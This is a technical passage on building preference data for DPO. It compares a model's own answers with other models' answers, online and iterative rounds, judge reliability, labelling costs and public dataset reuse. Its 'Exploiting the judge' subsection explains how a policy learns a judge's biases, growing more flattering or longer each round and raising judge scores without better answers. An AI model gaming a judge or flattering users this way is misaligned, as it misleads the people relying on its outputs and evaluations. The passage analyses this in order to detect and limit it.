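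Yet Pan and colleagues got good results from adding a small share of own rejected answers to a dataset from other sources. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results for the Tülu 3 SFT model:

| Share of own answers | Better chosen answers | Worse chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 27.7 |
| 20% | 39.2 | 27.4 |

Using such pairs for a tenth of the dataset was enough to produce the whole gain, which was more than twice as large when the chosen answers were good. Effects on the other tests were small and mixed. With the better chosen answers, the school mathematics score rose by 1.4 points and the truthfulness score fell by 1.9. A small share of these pairs may work even though a full dataset of them fails, because who wrote an answer is then a poor guide to whether it was chosen. Neither answer comes from the policy in most of the records, so the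 policy cannot lower its loss much just by moving away from its own style.

The most recent test covers seven European languages. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) took 20,000 English prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and translated them into six other languages. The 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM generated 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and a Skywork reward model scored them. Following Xiao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues paired the best answer with one scoring about two standard deviations below the mean. They then ran DPO once on each language and once on all seven together.

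EuroLLM improved on its untrained self in 10 of these 14 settings. Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure with answers from the 3-billion-parameter Aya model, and EuroLLM then gained at most 1.7 points in any setting and often nothing. They conclude that what matters is who wrote the data and not how good it is. The figures for joint training on all languages, which give the change in average score on a set of language-understanding tests, make the difference look smaller:

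| Language | EuroLLM's own answers | Aya's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The model's own answers did better in five of the seven languages, but the averages differ by only a fifth of a point. The largest gain in the 14 settings with own answers was 3.6 points, for Italian when EuroLLM was trained on Italian alone. With joint training, the Italian score fell by 1.3 points, and Zhang and colleagues describe the Italian results as noisy.

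The experiment cannot rule out quality as the cause, either. Aya is a third of EuroLLM's size, and the reward model scored its answers lower in every language. Zhang and colleagues also sampled Aya at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0.1 Aya's 64 answers were probably much alike, leaving less difference between the chosen and rejected ones. A fairer comparison would use a model as good as EuroLLM, sampled at the same temperature, and would also test both sources on open-ended requests. Training on EuroLLM's own answers produced clear gains on such requests, with the trained model winning between 54% and 58% of comparisons with the untrained one under the study's stronger judge. Zhang and colleagues report no such test with Aya's answers.

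### Where other models' answers did better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence against a universal rule in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They trained three models for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the answers came either from the model itself or from UltraFeedback's pool of other models. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs, so differences in labelling standards cannot explain the results. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Two of Zephyr's figures are approximate because they are derived from the reported gains.

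| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others' | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |
| Own | Others' | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Others' | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Others' | Others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |

After one round, Llama 3 had improved about three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers. Zephyr had improved more than twice as much from other models' answers as from its own. A gap of seven points on 805 questions is too large to be due to chance. The Phi-2 results are weaker evidence because, at a win rate of about 5%, the standard error is roughly 0.8 points, so most of the differences in its column could be due to chance.

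Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy has not yet learned annotators' preferences well and needs varied answers to do so. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it has learned them and needs high-quality answers, which it can now generate itself. On this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage from the beginning, while Zephyr reached it after one round on other models' answers. Zephyr's second-round results fit this explanation, since it gained 12.5 points from training on its own answers and only 3.0 from training on other models' answers again. Sun and colleagues also propose identifying a policy's stage by estimating whether its answers or those in the existing dataset are closer to the kind of text the annotator prefers.

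This explanation is plausible because Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's preference training, whereas this version of Zephyr had only had SFT. But the pool's variety may not be the only reason it helped Zephyr. The pool included GPT-4, and Zephyr started with a win rate of 8%, so many of the chosen answers must have been much better than anything Zephyr could write. Pan and colleagues' results on chosen answers suggest that such answers would help for their quality alone. Length also contributed. Zephyr's answers more than doubled in average length after a round of training on other models' answers, and grew by about half after a round on its own. The length-controlled score corrects for a judge's preference for long answers, but not for the useful content that a very short answer leaves out.

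For Li and Khashabi, the better source depends on the task. They ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts and had a strong reward model label both kinds of pair. They then split the AlpacaEval 2 results by type of request:

| Type of request | Own answers compared with others' |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.7 |
| Coding | +7.0 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

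The model's own answers may help most when an answer is right or wrong, and other models' answers when people may reasonably prefer different things. A model that solves a problem some of the time produces both correct and incorrect attempts in its own style, so the preference label reflects the error rather than a difference in style. A short story has no such error, and a pool of models produces more kinds of story than one model does.

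The evidence for this idea is limited by small samples. Even if one of the four categories had 200 of the 805 questions, a win rate of 30% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The advantage of other models' answers on creative writing and recommendations could therefore be due to chance. The advantage of the model's own answers in mathematics and coding is larger but still uncertain.

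Over all questions, the two sources hardly differed, and mixing them half and half did better than either:

| Policy and prompts | No DPO | Others' answers | Own answers | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
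| Tülu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |

With the same number of pairs, the mixture did better in all four settings, by more than five points for Tülu 3. This is better evidence than the split by task. Filtering the other models' answers by reward before mixing them in improved the results further.

It is harder to accept that the source makes no difference overall. Sun and colleagues found a gap of six points for the previous version of the same Llama model. Li and Khashabi's gains are also all small compared with those in other studies. Training on its own answers raised Llama's score by about three points in their study, while Xiao and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's by 21 using the best and worst of five answers. With other models' answers, the Tülu 3 SFT model gained six points in Li and Khashabi's study and nearly 24 in Pan and colleagues'. If Li and Khashabi's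 training settings changed the policy only slightly, any difference between the two sources would also look small. They acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible setting.

### Answers the policy doesn't produce

Annotators can only label the answers they are given. If the policy never mentions the deadline in its email summaries, every sampled summary will omit it. However carefully annotators choose among those summaries, the dataset will contain no pair in which a summary that mentions the deadline is preferred to one that doesn't.

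For answers that are rare but possible, the number of samples matters. If a good answer has probability $q$, then at least one of $n$ samples contains it with probability $1-(1-q)^n$:

| How often the policy writes the good answer | 2 samples | 5 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 6% |

With two samples per prompt, as in the original pipeline, an answer that the policy writes 1% of the time will appear for about one prompt in fifty. With Zhang and colleagues' 64 samples, it would appear for almost half of the prompts. If the policy writes the answer only 0.1% of the time, it usually won't appear even in 64 samples. The annotator also has to recognise the good answer when it does appear. Tajwar and colleagues advise sampling from the policy when good answers are unlikely. That advice therefore depends on the good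 answer not being too rare at the start, and on repeated rounds, in which a rare answer can become common.

The limit applies to what annotators see. Training can still push qualities that vary by degree beyond the range in the policy's samples, as it did with the bold headings. It is unlikely to teach the policy a fact it doesn't know or a method of proof it has never used, because comparing two failed attempts doesn't show what both are missing.

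Li and Khashabi tried to get more variety out of the policy itself. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, either at higher temperatures or with an explicit request for something different each time:

| How they got variety | AlpacaEval 2 | Average reward of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 26.9 | −9.4 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
| Temperature 3 | 26.2 | −10.8 |
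| Asking for a different answer | 21.4 | −10.8 |
| Half own answers, half other models' | 29.4 | −3.4 |

Higher temperatures mainly made the answers worse. Asking the model for a different answer left the policy three points lower after training than before, perhaps because once a model has given its best answer, any different one will be weaker. The other models' answers were different, and the reward model scored them much higher.

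## Collecting new pairs as the model changes

Even a dataset of the policy's own answers only reflects the policy before training. As DPO changes what the policy writes, more and more of the labels apply to answers it no longer gives, and researchers call such data stale. A developer can keep the dataset up to date by collecting new pairs during training, but has to pay to generate and label more answers.

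### How pairs go stale

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe two reasons the answers in a dataset differ from those the policy writes. The first is that another model may have written the dataset, and sampling the answers from the starting model removes this difference. The second is that the policy changes during training, so its answers gradually become different from those in the dataset, whoever wrote them.

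The policy's outputs can quickly drift away from those in the dataset. Suppose 1% of the policy's email summaries open with the deadline, and annotators prefer these to other summaries 62% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score difference of about 0.5. At the optimum of the DPO loss with β = 0.1, the odds of such a summary are e<sup>0.5/0.1</sup> ≈ 148 times what they were, so its share rises from 1% to 60%. The developer then needs to know which deadline-first summaries are good. Both summaries in a newly sampled pair would open with the deadline 36% of the time, but only one pair in 10,000 in the old dataset compares two such summaries. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the mismatch is smaller in practice.

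### Batches, rounds and online training

Developers collect pairs on one of three schedules:

| Schedule | When the answers are written | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single batch | Once, before DPO | LLM-jp-4, Olmo 3 |
| Repeated rounds (iterative DPO) | Before each round, by a recent version of the policy | Llama 3 |
| Online DPO | At every training step, by the current policy | Ministral 3 |

Training on a single batch of preference pairs is still common. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows Olmo 3's recipe, runs DPO on one set of 150,000 pairs after SFT on 2.1 million examples.

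The other two schedules use the same loop:

1. Draw a set of prompts.
2. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have an annotator pick the chosen and the rejected answer.
4. Train the policy on the new triplets with the DPO loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

In iterative DPO, the developer makes only a few passes through the loop, each covering thousands of prompts. In online DPO, each pass covers one training batch, which was 128 pairs in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They treat the sampled answers as fixed text when computing the gradient, so the DPO loss doesn't change.

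The developer also has to choose a reference model. Guo and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference throughout. Others replace it with the latest policy after each round, which lets the policy move further from where it started.

### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3 in 2024, collecting new human comparisons and new SFT data in each. Each pair contained answers from two recent models that could differ in their training data, so the answers came from models similar to the policy, but not always from the policy itself. For the SFT data, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best.

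Meta ran DPO only on the latest batches but trained the reward model on all comparisons collected so far. This makes sense if the reward model has to score many kinds of text, while DPO needs labels on the policy's current outputs. Annotators also received more complex prompts as the model improved, which kept the comparisons on tasks it still handled poorly.

The six rounds don't show how much the fresh comparisons contributed, because the SFT data, prompts and reward model also changed. Meta also tried online reinforcement learning, but found that DPO took less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

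### Models as annotators

People can't label pairs fast enough for online DPO. Guo and colleagues found that a policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which would require 256,000 labels at 128 pairs per step. They used a language model as the annotator instead, a method they call online AI feedback. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the annotator was the large version, which scored each pair in both orders.

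Human raters then compared the online policies with policies trained by ordinary DPO on an existing dataset:

| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On the summaries, the offline policy's win rate over the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online policy's kept rising.

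Fresh answers weren't the only difference, though. The offline policies learned from human labels and the online ones from the large PaLM 2 model's labels. When Guo and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges, much of the advantage disappeared. These are the online policy's win rates, with Google's Gemini Pro as the evaluator:

| Judge during training | Against the SFT model | Against offline DPO |
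|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 extra small, same size as the policy | 82% | 36% |
| PaLM 2 small | 87% | 47% |
| PaLM 2 large | 95% | 82% |

Online training did worse than training on the older human labels when the judge was the same size as the policy. On the helpfulness task, however, a policy trained with the extra-small judge beat offline DPO 59% of the time, even though the judge was one size smaller than the policy. A weak judge can therefore be good enough on some tasks, but fresh answers don't reliably make up for a weak judge.

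Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, need no separate judge. According to Guo and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, the policy writes new prompts, answers them, and judges its own answers. The argument for this approach is that picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. Its limit is that the judge can never be larger than the policy. The same-size results above give a rough idea of what to expect, although the judge there was a separate model that stayed fixed throughout. A policy that judges itself changes as it trains, which could improve its judgement or make it more likely to accept its own mistakes.

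Meta ran into a related problem when it generated coding data for SFT. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own solutions didn't help, and could make the model worse. Meta then ran the code and used the errors to correct the solutions, which gave the model an external source of truth.

### What explains the advantage of online training

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) made a fairer comparison by giving both methods the same preference information. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, standing in for human judges, labelled an existing dataset. The researchers trained the offline policy directly on those labels. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge new samples at every step. The online policy therefore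 had new answers to learn from but no extra information about the larger model's preferences.

Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal drift from the SFT model, because further training can raise a policy's score at first and lower it later. Online training generally did better at the same drift and reached a higher peak score on all four tasks. They tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss pushes the preferred response toward a fixed lead over the rejected one instead of an ever larger lead, and they expect similar results for DPO.

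They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The answers in the old dataset are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
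| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare this ability with the quality of what they write | Little correlation |
| The fault lies in contrasting two answers | Use SFT on the better answer of each pair | Gap remained on two of three tasks |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so the shuffled run differs only in when the policy sees each pair. A pair seems to help most when the policy is currently writing similar answers. The test with the finished policy's answers also fits this idea, because those answers were very good but unlike what the starting policy wrote. When Tang and colleagues built other offline datasets, pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model gave better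 results than pairs with both answers from later policies.

Timing doesn't have to be exact, since light shuffling did no harm and results became much worse only with heavier shuffling. This is the best argument for repeated rounds, which leave the data slightly stale but are much easier to run than online training. It also suggests a way to improve on a single batch without generating or labeling more answers. A developer with a budget for 60,000 labels could collect them in three rounds of 20,000, using newer versions of the policy in the later rounds.

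These results come from one older family of models and a simulated annotator. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and offline training on the shuffled pairs was also smaller for larger policies, so timing may matter less for the much larger models in use now.

### Ministral 3

Mistral used online DPO for its Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* describes how the current policy generates two answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and a pairwise reward model predicts which one people would prefer. If an answer gets stuck in an endless loop, it automatically becomes the rejected one. An old dataset may contain no such loops, so fresh samples are needed to detect when the policy starts producing them. The policy can also run tools while generating answers, so the pairs cover tool use.

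Mistral uses the reward model's probabilities as soft labels in the DPO loss, so pairs with nearly even odds have little effect on the policy. If the reward model gives one answer a 55% chance of being preferred, the loss counts that answer as the winner with weight 0.55 and as the loser with weight 0.45. The resulting update is proportional to 0.55 − σ(*u*), where *u* is the scaled difference in the DPO loss. At the start of training, σ(*u*) is 0.5, so this factor is 0.05, a tenth of what an ordinary label would give.

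Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO did. For its reasoning models, it ran online DPO after reinforcement learning and removed the written reasoning before the reward model scored the answers. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The smallest model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the online DPO version because it did better in internal human evaluations.

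### What each round costs

A new round means writing, scoring and training on another set of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), report total computation for several ways of running three rounds of online DPO. One version trains on every pair. Another generates every pair but trains on only 30% of them. The difference between the two is 70% of the training cost, which allows a rough estimate of how the total divides. The figures are in units of 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations:

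| Policy | Train on every pair | Train on 30% | Estimated cost of writing and scoring | Estimated cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.8 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Generating and scoring the answers took between 35% and 42% of the computation. They may take a larger share of the time, because a model generates one token at a time but can train on all the tokens of an answer at once.

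Training on fewer pairs does not reduce the work of generating answers, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues choose 30% of the prompts before the policy writes most of its answers. For Llama 3 8B, this lowered the total from 19.8 to 6.0, and the average score on tests with fixed answers was 42.8, against 42.4 for the full set. A random 30% of prompts had about the same total but scored 39.3. This is a better result for active selection than Oh and colleagues found.

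### Exploiting the judge

Repeated training on one judge's verdicts also teaches the policy the judge's mistakes. Suppose 5% of the policy's summaries flatter the user, and the judge wrongly prefers a flattering summary to a plain one 60% of the time. If each round reaches the optimum of the DPO loss with β = 0.5, the odds of flattery relative to the reference model become (0.6/0.4)<sup>1/0.5</sup> = 2.25 times as high. The share of flattering summaries then depends on whether the developer updates the reference model:

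| Reference model | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the SFT model | 5% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Replaced after each round | 5% | 11% | 21% | 37% |

Developers update the reference model between rounds so that good qualities compound. Small errors in the judge compound too, so a judge that slightly favors flattery can make the model more flattering each round. If the reference model stays fixed, further rounds have the same optimum, so flattery stops increasing.

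Zhang, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, associate a fixed reference model with stalled progress and exploitation of the reward model. Their comparison of update schedules doesn't settle the matter. They replaced the reference model either once per pass through the data or whenever the policy had drifted too far, and the scores differed by less than a quarter of a point.

The experiments confirm that judges become less reliable as the policy moves away from familiar text. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the smaller preference model agreed less and less with the large one as training went on, and the policy's true quality eventually fell. Guo and colleagues also tried online DPO with a fixed reward model, and the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one trained on a large language model's judgments. That reward model may have been a poorer judge from the start, so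 drift may not explain the whole difference.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels, as Meta did, addresses the cause directly. This is practical between rounds, but Guo and colleagues warn that it would greatly complicate online training. A better judge also helps, though perhaps not by much over a few rounds. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced a leading Skywork reward model with the weaker Starling, the score on open-ended requests, averaged across three policies, fell from 69.3 to 67.6.

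The judge that labels the training pairs should not also evaluate the result. In Oh and colleagues' work, the Beaver reward model still favoured a policy that had collapsed into giving empty answers, a failure that a single human reader would have noticed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with three newer models and got almost the same scores. This makes it unlikely that the gains depended on one evaluator's quirks, but they acknowledge that evaluators and reward models can share biases that people don't have.

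### Longer answers

Length is the easiest bias to notice as it builds up. In Sun and colleagues' test, Llama 3's answers grew 5% longer in the first round of training on its own answers and another 23% in the second. Guo and colleagues' online policies also wrote much longer summaries than the other policies did. Human raters still scored the online policy's summaries higher than others of similar length, so length doesn't explain all of its success.

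With a language model as judge, the developer can ask for shorter answers without collecting new labels. Guo and colleagues tried this on the helpfulness task:

| What the judge looked for | Average length in tokens | Human quality score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | About 120 | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short answers | About 90 | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short answers | About 40 | 3.26 |

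The judge's instructions control answer length. All three policies scored above the SFT model's 3.19, but the very short answers lost most of the gain. Some of that loss may come from raters who like long answers, and some from useful content that doesn't fit into 40 tokens. A developer who only wants to prevent padding should probably ask for moderately short answers.

### Fewer real differences between answers

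A successful round also leaves less for the next one to teach. If the policy gets the meeting date right with probability *p*, exactly one of two samples is right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*):

| How often the policy gets the date right | Pairs with one right and one wrong date |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

The judge still picks a winner in the remaining pairs. Once the policy is right 95% of the time, about nine labels in ten depend on something other than the date, such as length or tone. Labels from later rounds can therefore largely reflect the judge's biases, which do more harm as the useful differences run out. DPO with a small β makes this worse by concentrating probability on a few kinds of answer, so two samples are often nearly the same.

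Sampling more answers per prompt recovers some of the contrast. At 95% accuracy, eight samples include both a right and a wrong date 34% of the time, compared with 9.5% for two. A minimum margin removes near-ties, and Mistral's soft labels limit their influence. Harder prompts help for longer because they cover tasks the policy still fails. Meta's increasingly complex prompts served this purpose.

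### When another round stops paying

The number of useful rounds varies. Llama 3 gained slightly more from its second round on its own answers than from its first in Sun and colleagues' test, while Phi-2's score fell after one round. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw improvement in all three of their rounds.

A developer can test whether each new policy improves on the previous one by comparing their responses to prompts outside the training data, using people or a judge that didn't label the pairs. The test needs enough prompts to detect small gains. A 52% win rate on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts could easily be chance, but on 3,000 prompts it would be fairly good evidence of improvement.

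If the training judge's scores keep rising but the independent win rate stays near 50%, the policy is probably learning to raise its scores without giving better answers, and another round with that judge is likely to do harm. If both have levelled off and most prompts no longer produce a clear margin, the prompts are too easy, and replacing them is better than sampling more answers to them. Automatic benchmarks alone can be misleading, as they would have been for the smallest Ministral 3 model.

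## Reusing an existing dataset instead of building one

Each round of new preference pairs, including the first, takes money and computing time. Many developers save most of both by downloading published preference data. They then train on answers that other models wrote and preferences that other annotators gave. How much performance they lose depends on the dataset, the policy, and how much of the published data they keep.

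### Starting from a model that writes like the dataset

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO around pairs sampled from the reference model, but they also gave a procedure for public datasets:

1. If the SFT model that wrote the dataset's answers is available, start from that model and use it as the reference.
2. If it isn't, take another language model and fine-tune it on the dataset's chosen answers.
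3. Freeze a copy of the result as the reference model, then run DPO on the pairs.

The second step looks for the model that gives the chosen answers the highest average log-probability:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c)}\big[\log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues reused Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which contains 170,000 dialogues. Each ends with two answers from a large, unidentified model and a label for the one a person preferred. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a model without any instruction training, on the chosen answers alone and then ran DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting answers to test prompts with the dataset's chosen answers. The DPO policy beat the chosen answers, while the model that had only been fine-tuned did not. The policy therefore learned something from the labels that it hadn't learned by imitation, even though another model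 had written every answer.

Running SFT on the dataset before DPO makes the labels more relevant to what the policy writes. Suppose every email summary in a dataset opens with "Here is a summary of your email", which the policy never writes. Without SFT, DPO would change the relative probability of two texts that the policy would almost never produce. After SFT, the policy writes summaries like those in the dataset. You can't detect a mismatch from the DPO loss, because it starts at 0.693 either way.

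The procedure doesn't correct wrong labels or make the mistakes in the dataset match the ones the policy makes. For example, a small model can learn a large model's opening phrase and still get dates wrong that the large model got right, and the dataset will contain few labels about dates.

Because the new reference model is fine-tuned only on the chosen answers, it already favors what annotators preferred more than the original model did, and DPO then applies the same preference a second time. Suppose the original model wrote brief summaries half the time, and annotators chose the brief summary in 80% of the pairs that had one brief and one long. Both summaries are brief in a quarter of pairs and exactly one is brief in half of them, so 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of the chosen summaries are brief. A reference model that imitates them also writes brief summaries 65% of the time. At the optimum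 of the DPO loss with β = 1, the odds of a brief summary are four times those of the reference model. This raises the share of brief summaries from 65% to 88%, whereas starting from the original model would have raised it from 50% to 80%.

A bigger risk today is that the chosen answers are worse than the policy's own. Pythia had never learned to answer questions, so almost any decent answers would have helped it. But when Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on chosen answers from weaker models, its average score fell by almost eight points.

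Models that have already gone through good SFT can often skip fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) skipped this step when they ran DPO with the Tülu 3 preference data on six models whose developers had used other SFT data. Each model's average score still rose, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Rafailov and colleagues themselves accepted an imperfect match for their Reddit summaries, using comparisons of answers from a different SFT model trained in a similar way.

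### From full reuse to a new dataset

A developer can keep all or part of an old dataset. The first five choices below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the cost of mixing depends on what goes into the mixture.

| Choice | What the developer saves | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse everything | All writing and labelling | Control over prompts, answers and labels |
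| Filter out doubtful records | Almost as much | Some good records, and the balance between tasks may shift |
| Relabel the old answers | Writing new answers | The original annotators' judgement |
| Keep only the prompts | Finding or writing prompts | The original answers and labels, which may include costly human work |
| Build everything anew | Nothing | Time and money |
| Mix several sources | Depends on the sources | A clear view of where a problem came from |

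Labelling is a large part of the difference in cost. Geng and colleagues estimated that the GPT-4o ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or 3.7 cents per prompt, which usually covers rating four answers.

Human labels cost far more. Participants in the retest study described earlier earned $14 an hour. If reading two answers and choosing one takes three minutes, each comparison costs 70 cents at that rate, about 19 times as much as GPT-4o's ratings for a whole prompt. The next table applies these prices to datasets the size of UltraFeedback and Tülu 3.

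| Labels for each prompt | Price per prompt | 64,000 prompts | 271,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ratings of four answers | $0.037 | $2,400 | $10,000 |
| One human comparison | $0.70 | $45,000 | $190,000 |
| Three human votes on one pair | $2.10 | $134,000 | $569,000 |

The cost estimates for human annotation are rough and probably low, because they exclude recruiting, training and checking the annotators. People with a relevant degree or programming experience, like those who labelled HelpSteer3-Preference, would presumably charge more than $14 an hour.

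Training is cheap by comparison, at least for small models. Lambert and colleagues ran DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 in ten hours on eight H100 processors, which would cost $240 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. The 70-billion-parameter version took 19 hours on 64 processors, or about $3,600 at the same price. Someone who reuses the Tülu 3 data to train a small model therefore avoids nearly all of the combined cost of building a dataset and training on it.

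### How much public datasets differ

Djuhera and colleagues made the most direct comparison of public datasets. They trained the same models on five datasets, keeping each model's settings the same across datasets. The five include ORPO-DPO-mix, a collection of high-scoring pairs from several public sources, and Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected programs contain deliberately inserted bugs.

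The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both after SFT on the Tülu 3 data. The leaderboard column averages six tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, and the overall columns average 14 tests. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Preference data | Size | Llama, leaderboard | Llama, HumanEval | Llama, overall | Qwen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 62.9 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
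| Tülu 3 | 273,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO-DPO-mix | 44,000 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 63.0 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 60.1 | 70.7 | 50.2 | 58.1 |

The Tülu 3 data did best on both models and on all six others. Its size probably helped, since it has about 25 times as many records as HelpSteer2. It also had an advantage on the Llama model because some of its pairs contain answers from a closely related model, but that can't explain its lead on models from other families.

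Training a general model on a specialised dataset can weaken its other abilities. With the code data, Llama's HumanEval score rose by almost 13 points, but its score on ARC, a test of school science questions, fell by ten. Its overall average hardly changed because large gains on two related programming tests offset an average loss of 1.6 points on the other twelve. Qwen kept most of its general ability, so the same dataset can harm one model more than another. Weak general data can also do harm. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM 2 ended up slightly below its starting average after DPO on HelpSteer2.

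Fixed settings make the comparison tidy but not entirely fair, because a dataset may need a different learning rate. Lambert and colleagues found a striking case of this when they trained the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on two mixtures:

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 72.7 | 71.1 |

At the higher rate, the earlier mixture would have looked better. An early 8-billion-parameter version scored 55.7 before DPO. After DPO on UltraFeedback alone with the length-normalised loss, it scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the settings. A developer whose first attempt at reuse fails should try other settings before blaming the data.

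The older *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also compared whole datasets. As Djuhera and colleagues summarise it, synthetic datasets did better than human-annotated ones, and datasets with separate scores for several aspects did better than those with one overall label. The advantage of synthetic data may no longer hold. Djuhera and colleagues also trained on the human-labelled, single-turn part of HelpSteer3-Preference, and the two leaderboard averages they report were close to those for UltraFeedback. The training settings differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

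### Filtering the old records

Djuhera and colleagues scored every answer in the five datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the code data, where a bug is a clearer reason to reject an answer.

They interpret the remaining 20% to 30% as misaligned preferences, but a disagreement doesn't tell us which side is wrong. Suppose the dataset's labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 pairs, we would expect:

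| | Dataset's label is right | Dataset's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model is right | 722 | 128 |
| Reward model is wrong | 128 | 22 |

The two would then agree on 744 pairs, which is within the range that Djuhera and colleagues found. If the developer keeps only those pairs, 97% of the remaining labels are right, but the developer loses a quarter of the dataset, and half of the discarded labels were correct. The gain is smaller if the reward model makes the same mistakes as the annotators, which is likely for UltraFeedback because FsfairX was trained partly on its labels.

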